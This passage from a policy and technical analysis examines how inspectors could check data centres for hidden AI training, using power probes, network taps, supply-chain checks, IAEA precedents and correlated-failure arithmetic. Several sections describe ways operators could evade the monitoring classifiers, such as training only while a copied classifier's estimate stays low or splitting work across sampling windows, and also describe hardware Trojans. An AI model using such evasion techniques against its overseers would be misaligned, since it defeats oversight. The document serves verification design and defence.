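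Results for idle periods were less consistent. The monitor flagged 9% of them on the day that Kimpson used to set the threshold, but only 0.1% on the day before. Small background changes make up a larger share of the signal when a chip is idle. Kimpson's equipment may have added to the problem because it had no filter to keep very fast fluctuations from distorting the slower ones. These distortions could be much stronger than the real signal when the chip was idle.

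The table lists changes that could make a reference recording out of date, together with the nearest available measurements.

| Change | Why the old reference might fail | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Another day, with the same chip and work | Temperature and background activity vary | References from single decode runs flagged 22% of decode in a similar run two days apart |
| A new kind of declared work | It loads the chip differently | Without prefill in its reference, Kimpson's monitor flagged all prefill |
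| A replacement chip of the same model | Chips differ slightly | A100s agreed to within 2–3% on energy use, but Kimpson tested his monitor on one card |
| New firmware or driver | Clock speed and power management may change | Kimpson's stability test compared days, not software versions |
| New cooling or a move to another hall | Temperature affects speed and power use | Meta's cluster varied in speed by 1–2% over the day |

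New kinds of work require new recordings. For a replacement chip or a firmware update, the cautious choice is to make a new recording until tests show that the old one still works. At 1.4 hours per chip, the 500 replacements in the earlier calculation would require about 700 hours of supervised recording a year. Each update to all ten thousand chips would require up to 14,400 chip-hours of recording, unless the inspectors could show that recordings from a small sample were good enough for the rest.

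## Who makes the monitoring equipment and how it is checked

Inspectors who bring their own devices still depend on the companies that make them. When the verifier in our example replaces the chips' power counters with current probes, it stops relying on Nvidia's sensors and firmware and relies instead on the makers of the probe, the digitiser (which turns the probe's signal into numbers) and the computer that stores the readings. The switch helps only if these suppliers are easier to check than Nvidia, or have less reason to help the operator.

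In the published experiments, Gargiulo and Kulp used a coil from Shenzhen Micsig Technology, a Chinese company, and a PicoScope digitiser on an H200 that a third company, Amodo Design, hosted for them. The suppliers didn't matter because nobody had a reason to tamper with the equipment. But American inspectors who took the same coil into a Chinese data centre would be relying on a company that answers to the government they were checking, and that government might order the company to alter the devices it sold them. Chinese inspectors in an American data centre might prefer the Shenzhen coil because its maker answers to their own government.

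### Parts that inspectors can and can't check

A coil is only a loop of wire, so inspectors can test it with a known current and cut a few samples open. The electronics behind it are harder to check. A doctored digitiser could pass every test until it received a secret cue, then play back a stored recording of permitted work.

The table sorts the main parts of a power monitor and a network tap by how easily inspectors can check them.

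| Part | What it does | A simple check | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current coil | Picks up changes in the current | Run a known current through the cable | Very little |
| Amplifier and digitiser | Turn the coil's signal into numbers | Compare with another company's instrument | A function that waits for a cue |
| Optical splitter | Copies the light in a fibre | Measure the light going in and coming out | Very little |
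| Transceiver | Turns light into bits and bits into light | Compare its output with another company's | Hidden functions in its signal processor |
| Processor and memory | Hash, sign or store the data | Repeat the calculation on another processor | Backdoors and leaked keys |
| Clock | Records when a reading took place | Compare with other clocks | Brief errors |
| Enclosure and seal | Show whether anyone has opened the device | Look for damage | A good counterfeit |

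*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on treaty verification, makes a similar distinction between parts that are easy to check and parts that are not. Both sides can inspect a splitter because they only have to confirm that it contains no logic. If the inspection destroys the splitter, inspectors should be able to unplug any splitter without warning and take it to a laboratory. The transceiver next to it is harder to check because a fast link needs a sophisticated processor to turn light into bits. According to the draft, securing the supply of such processors takes years and expensive facilities, even when only one country's security agencies have to trust them.

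A power monitor can probably use much simpler electronics than a tap. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only about 39,000 readings a second. That is slightly below the rate of a music CD, so a verifier could choose from many suppliers of cheap digitisers. A slower device should also worry the operator less. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's structure, its weights and users' text. A monitor that can't record the fastest fluctuations would probably reveal less to a spy.

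### Suppliers in common with AI chips

The overlap with AI chip makers is most direct in networking. Nvidia makes NVLink and NVSwitch, which connect its chips, and in 2020 it bought Mellanox, the main maker of equipment for InfiniBand, a fast server network. Baker and colleagues suggest that taps could go on network cards, InfiniBand connections or switches. In a data centre full of Nvidia equipment, the verifier might therefore use one Nvidia product to check another.

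Suppose Nvidia adds an output to its switches that copies a random sample of the traffic for the inspectors. This would work well against an operator that couldn't alter the switch's firmware. But if Nvidia wanted to help the operator, its chips could mark the packets belonging to a hidden training run, and the switch could leave those packets out of the sample. The inspectors would then receive only genuine packets but have a misleading record of the traffic.

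A splitter on the fibre leading into the switch would copy the marked packets along with the rest. If the verifier could afford splitters on only a few links, it could still use them to check the switches. It would briefly record all the traffic on a link and see whether each kind of packet appeared in the switch's sample as often as it should. The gateway described earlier has a similar weakness, since *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* allows the gateway to include ordinary network cards. A verifier that distrusts Nvidia would have to buy these cards from another company.

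The gateway could instead use FPGAs, chips whose circuits the buyer configures after purchase. The factory doesn't know how the buyer will configure an FPGA, which makes it harder to plant a backdoor that affects a particular function. But AMD, one of the largest suppliers of FPGAs since it bought Xilinx in 2022, also sells AI chips. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes most of AMD's advanced chips, as well as Nvidia's. FPGAs and AI chips are also designed with some of the same software. CST, a council that advises the British government on science and technology, names Cadence and Synopsys as suppliers of specialised chip design tools.

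Sharing a foundry is less serious than sharing a designer, because a dishonest foundry would have to alter both the AI chip and the monitor in ways that work together. The verifier can also use a different foundry. Scher and Thiergart note that a separate processor for verification needs far less performance than an AI chip, so an older factory could make it. A leading-edge factory costs about $20 billion, according to CST, but the United States and China already have factories for older kinds of chip, so each could make the processors for its own inspectors.

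The industry association for American defence companies reached a similar conclusion about weapons. It judged that the most demanding designs couldn't consist entirely of trusted chips, and advised engineers to "wrap & monitor" the untrusted ones (NDIA 2017). A trusted monitor around an untrusted AI chip follows the same principle. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to three years to add a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers.

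### Hidden functions in a chip

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) says the risk of a Trojan is greatest in the early stages of design and manufacture. Guards at the data centre won't help if the monitor already contains a Trojan when it arrives. According to *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), flaws introduced before fabrication can go unnoticed until the chip is in use, and looking for them still takes a lot of skilled labour.

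Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, compared ways to detect such changes at each stage from design to manufacture. They concluded that no single technique gives enough protection. *Fingerprinting* lists three of the attacks they considered:

- A designer buys a ready-made block of circuitry from another company, and the block has a hidden function.
- The foundry tampers with the trace elements mentioned earlier, called dopants, that determine how each transistor behaves.
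- Someone puts a different piece of silicon inside the package.

Opening a few sample packages should reveal swapped silicon, and reviewers might find a malicious block in the design files. Altered dopants are the hardest to find. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) proposed this attack in *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*. It adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged. They also noted that nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice.

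A small change of this kind could let an attacker forge a monitor's readings. Suppose the monitor signs its readings with a secret key made from 128 random bits, and a Trojan in the random-number generator fixes 96 of them. Whoever planted the Trojan would then have to guess only 32 bits, and an ordinary computer could try all 4.3 billion or so possible keys.

Researchers disagree about how discouraging this is. Baker and colleagues cite work suggesting that inspectors could find some Trojans made from analogue circuits by stripping and scanning only part of a chip. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, by Flashbots, a group that works on blockchain technology, calls a verifiable supply chain "within reach" and cites existing research on its pieces. This view is compatible with Ilhan and colleagues' conclusion, because several imperfect methods may be adequate together.

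Ilhan and colleagues recommend combining methods in this way and concentrating on the chips whose corruption would do the most damage. In a monitor, that would be the processor that signs or hashes the data, which is much simpler than an AI chip, so the same effort should give more assurance. They also suggest that neutral organisations could do some of the checking, which might help if a company refused to show its designs to a rival government.

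### Open designs, random dismantling and duplicates

The operator also needs to check the monitor, because the device might steal its secrets or sabotage its chips, whereas the verifier worries about false readings. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides agree on one design, make it as simple as possible and publish it, perhaps after developing it together. If both countries used the same device in their own data centres, neither could add a weakness to the design without exposing its own data centres. The operator could also keep the monitors off the internet, so that the verifier couldn't send a harmful command to thousands of them at once.

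Joint development succeeded only with extremely simple chips in the nuclear arms-control work mentioned earlier. The working draft quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". A published design doesn't show that the factory followed it, so inspectors would also have to watch the manufacturing or take finished devices apart.

Monitors are cheap enough for inspectors to take some apart. Suppose the two sides buy a hundred gateways and choose ten at random to install and another twenty to dismantle. If the supplier has doctored only one, that one has a 10% chance of being installed. If the supplier has doctored twenty, the chance that at least one is installed rises to about 90%, but the inspectors then have more than a 99% chance of dismantling at least one. This works only if the inspectors recognise a doctored device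 when they open it.

*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a discussion on a Flashbots forum, suggests a way to test whether a laboratory would find hardware Trojans. The organisers register every chip in a batch and secretly include some altered ones. They also make a record of which ones they altered, which they can reveal later but can't change. A laboratory that misses these chips would probably miss real Trojans too. The discussion leaves the problem of false claims unsolved. The examination destroys the chip, so a dishonest laboratory could claim to have found a backdoor and nobody could repeat the test. If the chip proves its identity with an internal secret, the remains might not show which chip it was. Two laboratories, one for each side, could reduce the risk of false claims by examining chips together.

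A verifier can also install two devices from different suppliers and compare their results. This works best with taps, because two processors that haven't been tampered with will get the same answer when they hash the same data. Two current probes always differ slightly, so the verifier has to tolerate some disagreement, and a cheat might exploit that tolerance. The comparison also fails if both devices contain the same corrupt component, such as a digitiser chip used in both brands of probe.

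In the gateway's design for network data, each side has its own processor and splitters let each check the other's output, so the two sides don't need a processor they both trust. The working draft also guards against messages hidden in the light itself, for example in slight changes of wavelength. The operator removes such changes by converting the signal from light to electricity and back before it leaves, and the verifier uses another splitter to confirm that the data are unchanged.

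Each side could also put its own probe around the same power cable, which would give the operator its own evidence if it wanted to dispute an alarm. But the verifier's device could still record more than the sides had agreed, so the operator would want to inspect it and control what it sent out.

### Shared instruments in nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have long had to decide how far to trust equipment that the party being inspected can handle. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. In a large automated plant, the operator, the national regulator and the IAEA may all need the same measurement, and separate instruments for each would be expensive. The IAEA also has a legal duty to use the state's own accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication.

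Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, explain the conditions under which the IAEA shares an instrument with the people it is inspecting. Its inspectors assume that their opponent has the resources of a state, owns a copy of the instrument and knows everything about it except the passwords and secret keys. The opponent can also make exact counterfeits of the enclosure. The main precautions are:

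1. The IAEA takes part in the design from an early stage. Adding protection afterwards has proved expensive and may be impossible.
2. Specialists look for weaknesses in the instrument as this particular plant will use it, in addition to the usual approval tests.
3. A deputy director general approves the arrangement.
4. Enclosures that show signs of tampering cover the instrument, its sensors and its cables. The seals belong to the IAEA or to both parties.
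5. The instrument authenticates its data before anyone has a chance to change them.
6. Nobody opens the instrument unless the IAEA is present, and only the IAEA installs software updates.

Authenticated data come from the right sensor, at the right time, without alteration, but the sensor may still have measured the wrong thing. A nuclear plant operator could put shielding or another radiation source near the detector, and a data centre operator could run an extra wire through the current coil. The coil responds to the total current inside its loop, so current in the extra wire could cancel part of the training signal or add a false one. To prevent this, the inspectors would have to seal a stretch of the cable as well as the probe.

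Tolk and Zendel also advise the IAEA not to share measurements until the operator has made its declaration, because the operator could otherwise adjust the declaration to exploit measurement errors. If a power meter in our data centre read 2% too low, an operator that knew this could hide work using as much power as 200 of its ten thousand chips.

The gateway, by contrast, immediately gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives. This is safe for hashes, because the operator could calculate them anyway and they contain no measurement error. But a live copy of the power readings would show the operator how close it was to setting off an alarm. The monitor could instead send encrypted readings to both sides and give the operator the key after the operator had declared its work. The operator could then confirm that the monitor had sent only what the two sides had agreed to.

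Inspectors can sometimes use the operator's own sensor. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) describes a device that fits into the signal path close to the sensor and sends inspectors an authenticated, byte-for-byte copy of the data. Engineers have tested it at the Springfields nuclear site in Britain. A similar device could copy readings from the power meters already in a rack, so the verifier would not have to install its own.

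Copying the data could stop an operator from altering readings on their way to the inspectors, but it wouldn't satisfy a verifier that distrusts the meter's maker. If Nvidia had designed the meter to give false readings, the inspectors would receive the same false readings. The IAEA sometimes uses data from equipment it doesn't trust, but mostly to check whether the data are consistent with other evidence.

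The IAEA precedent leaves open who should control the monitors under a treaty between rivals. The IAEA can insist on being present whenever someone opens an instrument because it is an international body that both sides have accepted. An American operator would be much less willing to give Chinese inspectors sole control of a sealed box beside its chips. Seals that belong to both sides, which the IAEA already allows, would probably be easier to accept.

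### Custody, calibration and repair

Seals alone are not enough against an opponent that can counterfeit them. In the working draft, cameras, sensors or guards would watch the equipment for as long as it is in use, and the draft suggests choosing guards from different backgrounds. Gargiulo and Kulp also think a probe would need protection against tampering and probably continuous monitoring on site. Someone would also have to watch the devices on their way from the factory, since an opponent could swap a whole shipment before the inspectors sealed anything.

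In a new data centre, the builders could leave a short, visible stretch of cable for the probes and put the meters in one room. The IAEA recommends considering inspections from the start of a nuclear plant's design because later changes are expensive. Inspectors in an existing data centre have to seal whatever cables they can reach.

How often a probe needs calibration depends on its purpose. The coil that Gargiulo and Kulp used should give 50 millivolts for each ampere of changing current. Their classifier ignores the overall strength of the signal, so it could probably tolerate a gradual change in the coil's sensitivity. A meter that measures total energy has to stay accurate, because any error changes the amount of work an operator could hide. To check such a meter, the two sides could bring a known electrical load to the site and measure it with both the meter and their own instruments.

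Clocks are less of a problem. Power use during training rises and falls about once a second, so an ordinary clock is accurate enough to detect the pattern. In the gateway design, both sides record when a hash reaches them, so neither has to trust a clock inside the tap.

Monitors will also break down. If 2% of ten thousand probes failed each year and each took a week to replace, the verifier would lose readings for about 0.04% of chip time. That is like leaving about four chips unobserved all year, far too few for a large training run. An operator would have to break a suspiciously large number of probes to hide a run that size. Tolk and Zendel warn that an opponent who knows when a device has failed can exploit the failure, so a probe shouldn't have a warning light that the operator can see.

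The operator would want to destroy a broken tap because its memory may contain customers' data, but the verifier would want to check it for sabotage. They could destroy the memory together and send the remaining parts to a laboratory they both supervise. The working draft proposes fixing the taps' functions in hardware, which would make them easier to protect because neither side could load new software. But if someone later found a flaw in that hardware, inspectors would have to replace every affected tap.

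## When external evidence is independent of on-chip reports

Two sources of evidence are independent to the extent that what makes one wrong does not make the other wrong, so the same two sources can be independent under one kind of deception but not another. Suppose telemetry and a current probe both indicate that a chip in our data centre is doing only inference. If the operator has forged the telemetry, the probe's reading is still correct and gives the verifier good evidence. But if the operator has disguised training so that the chip's power use resembles inference, both sources may misleadingly indicate inference.

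Agreement between external evidence and on-chip reports does not show whether the two are independent. They should agree if both are accurate, since they describe the same chip, but they will also agree if they share a flaw.

### Five tests for a shared cause of error

Before relying on two sources, a verifier can ask five questions about them.

1. Do they use different sensors? A rack meter that merely adds up the chips' own power readings is another form of telemetry.
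2. Do the data travel by different paths? If both sets of readings pass through the operator's server, one malicious program can alter both. The same is true if one computer analyses them.
3. Did someone calibrate them separately? An external meter that inspectors have adjusted to match the chip's counter will repeat the counter's errors.
4. Are they in separate custody? One technician with access to both could tamper with both.
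5. Could a single act deceive both? The verifier has to look for such acts by trying them.

A clip-on coil and Nvidia's telemetry use different sensors, and their data take different paths if the inspectors store the coil's signal on their own recorder. The calibration is less certain to be independent, because Kimpson and colleagues took their figures for energy per operation from the A100's own counter. If that counter read 10% too high, a verifier using those figures with an accurate external meter would allow about 10% more energy than the declared work needs. The operator could then use the difference for hidden work.

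External probes and on-chip reports may rely on the same analysis software, which is easy to overlook. Rahman and Tajdari describe a worst case in which a developer infiltrates the regulator, swaps its classifier for a compromised version and also tampers with the chips. A probe would not help if the compromised classifier also interpreted the probe's readings.

The fifth test is the hardest to pass because separate sensors, paths, calibration and custody protect the measurement but do not control the chip's behaviour. To apply the test, inspectors could first send false telemetry and check that the probe's result stays the same. They could then run disguised training on a few chips and count how often the telemetry and the probe both miss it.

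### How often both sources miss

Let *m*<sub>1</sub> be the fraction of hidden training runs that one source misses and *m*<sub>2</sub> the fraction that the other misses. The fraction that both miss is

*m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ*√(*m*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>1</sub>)*m*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>2</sub>))

The correlation, *ρ*, measures how strongly the two sources tend to miss the same runs. It is 0 if they miss runs independently, and 1 if they always miss the same runs.

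Suppose each source misses 10% of hidden runs. If their misses are uncorrelated, 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of hidden runs escape both. If *ρ* is 0.5, the formula adds 0.5 × 0.09, and 5.5% escape both. The second source then cuts the miss rate by 45%, whereas a verifier that assumed independence would expect a 90% cut. Even a *ρ* of 0.1 raises the joint miss rate to 1.9%, almost double the uncorrelated rate, because the uncorrelated rate is so low.

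A verifier can directly measure how often both sources miss hidden training. In 200 trials with hidden training, it should expect about 2 joint misses if the sources are uncorrelated and about 11 if *ρ* is 0.5. That difference is usually large enough to tell the two cases apart.

The formula applies when the verifier raises an alarm whenever either source detects training. This rule increases false alarms. If each source wrongly flags 1% of permitted work, and the errors are uncorrelated, together they wrongly flag about 2%. Requiring both sources to flag training would reduce false alarms to 0.01%, but the verifier would then miss 19% of hidden runs instead of 1%.

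Telemetry and a current probe probably tend to miss the same workloads, since small-scale training mixed with decoy inference was the best disguise against both. In the hardest cases, Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier missed about 57% of this disguised training, and Gargiulo and Kulp's probe classifier missed 52% before they added their rule for finding the optimiser update. At those rates, the two sources together would miss about 30% if their misses were uncorrelated, and 52% if telemetry also missed everything the probe missed. The true figure is unknown because the two studies used different recordings and somewhat different versions of the disguise.

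The probe and the telemetry are likely to miss some of the same cases, because the optimiser update in this disguise lasts only about 50 milliseconds. That is too short to stand out in the probe's five-second averages or, probably, in telemetry sampled once a second. The added rule removes that weakness from the probe but not from the telemetry. It also limits what the two can miss together, since they never miss more than the better one does alone.

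### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Software engineers had a similar problem when they tried to make critical programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program and combining the outputs by vote. Knight and Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program, and the researchers ran each version on a million test inputs. Individual versions rarely failed, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than would be expected if they failed independently. Some inputs were hard enough that programmers working separately got them wrong.

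Algirdas Avižienis and others who had developed the voting method objected that the experiment lacked a rigorous process for making the programs diverse and that the students had not tested their work enough. Knight and Leveson replied that they had tested the assumption of independence, and had not claimed that multiple versions were useless. Both arguments apply to monitoring. A verifier can probably reduce correlation by choosing sources that work in very different ways, but it shouldn't assume that using two teams or two suppliers is enough. Small-scale training, for example, is a hard case for both the probe and the telemetry.

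### When the operator chooses the disguise

The students' errors were accidental, but an operator that wants to hide training will look for cases in which both sources fail, so average miss rates can be very misleading.

Suppose there are a hundred possible disguises. Telemetry always misses ten of them and always catches the rest. The probe also always misses ten and catches the rest, but only one disguise defeats both. Across all hundred, each source misses 10% and the pair misses 1%, so *ρ* is 0 and the sources look independent. But an operator that knows which disguise defeats both will use it every time, and the verifier will miss everything. The verifier should therefore plan for the worst disguise it can find and treat the average as a measure of performance against operators that cheat carelessly.

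An operator could find such a disguise by experiment. In the last round of Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the evader ran a copy of the classifier alongside its own work. The evader trained while the copy's estimated probability of training was below 30% and switched to other work when the estimate rose. This and similar tricks evaded the classifier up to 94% of the time, until the researchers retrained it. An operator with a probe and copies of both classifiers could train only while both estimates were low, though it would presumably have less time to train.

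Rahman and Tajdari argue that the effort of evading detection adds up when a regulator monitors the device, the cluster and the facility at once. This is true if the operator needs a different way to hide its activity at each layer, but not if one method works at all three.

Small differences between monitors can make evasion harder for the operator. In another test, the evader knew the classifier looked at five-second stretches, so it placed four seconds of training across the boundary between two of them. Each stretch then contained only two seconds of training, and the classifier tended to label it as the other work. A second monitor whose stretches began 2.5 seconds later would have had all four seconds in one stretch. If the verifier also chose the starting times at random, the operator could not plan around them.

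Keeping a detail secret helps only if the operator can't work it out for itself. The operator owns thousands of the chips and can buy a probe, so it can learn what the sensors record, but it can't easily learn the verifier's thresholds or which features a classifier uses. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some parts of a verification system so that outsiders can test them, while keeping other parts confidential.

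### Four cases of dishonesty

Which evidence can still be trusted depends on who is cheating. Each row of the table assumes that everyone it doesn't name is honest and that the inspectors have sealed their devices.

| Who is dishonest | On-chip evidence that holds | External evidence that holds | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | Attestation of the chip and its system software, unless the operator attacks the hardware; telemetry only if the chip protects and signs it | Probes, meters and taps | The operator controls its own software but has neither the maker's keys nor the inspectors' devices |
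| The chip maker | None by itself | Readings of current and traffic, and re-runs on another company's chips | The maker supplies the keys, the firmware and often the reference chips, but not the sensors |
| The operator and the maker together | None | The same readings and re-runs, with more gaps | The maker can build in hidden speed, power smoothing or transmitters for the operator to use |
| A supplier of monitors | Whatever the verifier could already trust | Devices from other suppliers, and simple parts such as coils and splitters | A corrupt monitor can't alter what the chip signs |

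On-chip and external evidence support each other best when only the operator is dishonest. Attestation can show that a chip runs approved firmware, and an external probe can give evidence of the chip's workload. To falsify both kinds of evidence, the operator would have to defeat the chip maker's cryptography and also alter the workload to produce misleading probe readings.

When only the maker is dishonest, the operator may need the external evidence more than the verifier does. Suppose a Chinese company honestly runs inference on American chips, but the maker has altered the firmware so that the chips report training. The signatures on the reports would be valid, so the company could not refute the reports by checking them. Its own probe on the power cable could give it grounds to dispute them.

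If the operator and the chip maker conspire, the verifier has the least evidence, but the conspiracy also involves the most people. Baker and colleagues interviewed an expert who had worked in hardware manufacturing and who said that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing chip design. Such a change needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail. The operator would also need engineers to use the hidden feature and do the forbidden training. Any of these people might tell the inspectors, though a government could reduce that risk by choosing a small group and watching its members closely.

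The last row assumes that the chip maker doesn't also supply the monitor. If Nvidia supplies both the chips and the switches that sample their traffic, a verifier that suspects Nvidia can't count the two as separate sources.

### Operators that design their own chips

Some operators are also chip makers. Google designs its TPUs and runs them in its own data centres, and Amazon does the same with its Trainium chips. For a verifier checking such a company, the first three cases in the table become one, because if the operator is dishonest, so is the maker.

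When the company being monitored makes its own chips, on-chip reporting gives the verifier almost no independent evidence about it. If Google ran our data centre with its own chips, it would hold the keys that authenticate them, write the firmware that measures them and own the servers that collect their telemetry. Rahman and Tajdari want protections for telemetry, such as signed readings. These would stop an employee or a cloud customer from forging the data, but the company could still sign false readings. Google could use the same reports to police customers who rent its TPUs, because those customers don't control the firmware.

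External monitoring also has less to rely on when a company makes chips only for its own use. Makers that sell chips have a commercial reason to advertise their full speed, which limits how much they can hide from a verifier. A company that keeps its chips has less reason to advertise their speed, and outsiders have fewer chances to take them apart. The verifier may have to get its reference chips and wiring diagrams from the company it is checking, which could falsify them without a partner's cooperation.

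The verifier can limit the damage by choosing reference chips at random from the operator's racks and measuring their speed itself. TPUs have one technical advantage. Baker and colleagues note that they have long produced repeatable results and that Google trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure. Inspectors re-running work on sampled TPUs could therefore demand a much closer match to the original results, although the effects of a backdoor common to all TPUs would also repeat exactly. A company that designs its own chips usually still hires a foundry to make them, and the foundry's production records could give the verifier a separate count of the chips.

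A chip maker and an operator can be linked even if they have different owners. Baker and colleagues allow for a treaty in which the party proving its compliance is a government that controls the companies on its territory. Chinese inspectors might therefore treat Nvidia and an American cloud provider as one opponent, while American inspectors in the same building could reasonably treat them as separate.

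### Are the six layers "largely independent"?

Baker and colleagues claim that states could eventually verify compliance through six "largely independent" layers. One layer uses security features in the chips, another uses network taps, and a third uses analogue sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They say a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance alone.

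The share of violations that escape detection depends heavily on how many monitoring layers are independent. If each of six layers missed 30% of violations and all six were independent, about 0.07% would escape. If the six overlapped so much that they worked only as well as three independent layers, 2.7% would escape, or 37 times as many.

Baker and colleagues formed the layers by grouping methods with similar assumptions and trying to keep each method in only one group. This is a sensible way to look for independence, but methods in different groups can still fail together. Baker and colleagues do not estimate how often that would happen.

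The layers based on taps and sensors both send sensitive records to trusted clusters for analysis, so a corrupt trusted cluster could undermine both. Both also need cameras, seals and inspectors to protect their equipment. The sensor layer relies on re-running declared work as well, since a power meter can't confirm that the declaration is true. Baker and colleagues concede that taps placed further from the chips might only supplement these re-runs, not provide a separate guarantee.

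Reference chips link the sensor layer to the on-chip layer. If the verifier learns what permitted work looks like from the maker's chips, a backdoor in those chips can corrupt the reference as well as the on-chip reports. Baker and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest two alternatives besides the mathematical models mentioned earlier. The operator could convert its code to run on hardware that the verifier trusts, or the verifier could imitate the whole chip in software. One of their interviewees estimated that imitation would take about 10,000 times as much computation as the original work, so imitating one second of a chip's work would take the equivalent of nearly three hours of chip time, which is practical only for very small samples.

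The three layers based on people are more plausibly independent of the technical ones, because a hidden circuit doesn't make an engineer less likely to report a violation. They can also make technical failures less likely, since defeating a probe or a chip's security takes staff who might report it. Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. However, an operator that used a small, closely watched team could weaken all three layers at once. Baker and colleagues also expect automation to reduce the number of people involved.

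"Largely independent" fairly describes how technical evidence relates to human evidence, and how on-chip reports relate to external readings when only the operator is suspect. When the chip maker is suspect too, the phrase overstates how independent the technical layers are of each other. The claim also describes what states could eventually build. Baker and colleagues think determined cheats could probably get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until research makes substantial progress.

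### Combining the sources or keeping them apart

A verifier with both kinds of evidence can feed them into one system or analyse them separately. Harack and colleagues favour adding parallel streams of data, such as power, heat and sound, each protected by its own security hardware. Anyone who tampers with the hardware would then have to falsify every stream consistently, because one accurate stream could expose the tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp likewise suggest combining readings from an external probe with other sensors. The probe records one signal in fine detail, while telemetry covers many signals coarsely, including memory use, which a probe can't measure directly.

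Combining evidence can also reveal a violation that neither source would reveal alone. Suppose a verifier raises an alarm only for scores in the top 1% for permitted work, and a chip's scores from the two sources each just reach the top 5%. Neither score triggers an alarm. If the two scores are independent for permitted work, only 0.25% of it would score that high on both, so the verifier should investigate. If the scores usually rise together, two high scores are much weaker evidence of a violation.

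But a combined system can allow false on-chip reports to cancel out good external evidence. Suppose the telemetry suggests a 5% chance of training and the probe suggests an 80% chance. A system that averaged them would get 42.5% and raise no alarm if its threshold were 50%. With two separate systems, the probe would have raised an alarm and the disagreement would have been visible. A more complex classifier could make the same mistake if it had learned to rely on telemetry by training on recordings in which none was forged.

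Harack and colleagues add that complex combinations of cryptographic systems can fail in new ways. Each extra channel may also leak secrets. They cite evidence that someone could extract data from a GPU by reading its power use 1,000 times a second, even with confidential computing switched on. Precisely timestamped readings might help to locate a military data centre. Aggregated power data are less likely to leak secrets, and the verifier could restrict analysis of detailed data to a secure facility. An operator might reasonably accept two channels but refuse a third.

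The best compromise is probably to collect and analyse each source separately, record both results, and only then compare them. The verifier would raise an alarm if either source detected training or if their results differed by more than their normal errors allow. It could also use a combined score to look for weaker signs of training, as long as a low combined score could not cancel an alarm from one source.

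For network taps, Harack and colleagues ask whether two or more independently designed systems could hash the same traffic, with only the operator's system keeping a readable copy. A third system from a credible outside party would allow further checks, and any mismatch could alert everyone automatically. With two systems, a mismatch shows that something is wrong but not which system is at fault. If a third system's hashes match those from one of the two, that suggests the other is at fault, unless the matching systems contain the same faulty part.

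### What a disagreement can reveal

If an operator falsifies only the on-chip reports or only the external evidence, the two will usually disagree. A disagreement is therefore useful, but it does not prove a violation, since broken equipment and innocent work can also cause one.

| On-chip evidence | External evidence | Explanations to check |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry indicates inference | Probe indicates training | Forged or replayed telemetry; unusual permitted work; a faulty probe |
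| Telemetry indicates training | Probe indicates inference | Tampering with the probe or cable; power smoothing; a classifier error; false reports by the maker |
| Telemetry indicates an idle chip | Server's power use is high | Forged telemetry; work on the server's main processor; hidden equipment |
| Attestation is valid | Re-run doesn't match the tapped traffic | A false declaration; rounding differences; a fault in the tap or cluster |

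An operator has little reason to forge telemetry that makes it look guilty, so if the telemetry indicates training but the probe doesn't, inspectors should examine the probe before concluding that the telemetry is false. Attestation can be valid even when a re-run fails, because approved system software can run undeclared work.

The size of a disagreement can help too. Suppose a chip's telemetry averages 200 watts overnight, while a separate meter averages 550 watts. The 350-watt gap is far more than ordinary meter error. If it appeared on all ten thousand chips, it would total 3.5 megawatts and should show up in the building's power and cooling measurements. Readings from a meter on a whole server are harder to interpret because they include the main processor and fans, which the AI chip's own reading leaves out.

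When a probe disagrees with a chip's telemetry, inspectors can often find the cause by swapping the probe with the one on a neighbouring chip. If the disagreement moves with the probe, the probe is probably faulty. If it stays with the chip, they should check the chip, its cable and the server's software. They can then run a known program on the chip and see whether the probe or the telemetry gives the expected result. An operator who has been forging telemetry might stop as soon as the inspectors arrive, so the inspectors should compare the new readings with the ones they already hold.

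Baker and colleagues describe how a verifier could respond if the cause remained unclear. It would first ask the operator for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides, like those set up under arms-control treaties. It could then check more chips or records in the suspicious area, and after that ask for tests that reveal more of the operator's information. In an extreme case, it could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation, which would be expensive if the alarm were false.

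An operator could try to exploit this caution by causing many small disagreements, each with a plausible excuse, until the inspectors stopped investigating them. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to deter anyone from committing a large violation through many ambiguous ones. The inspectors could also record the disagreements at each site. If accidental faults cause about ten a month, the inspectors should investigate a month with fifty, even if the operator can explain each one.
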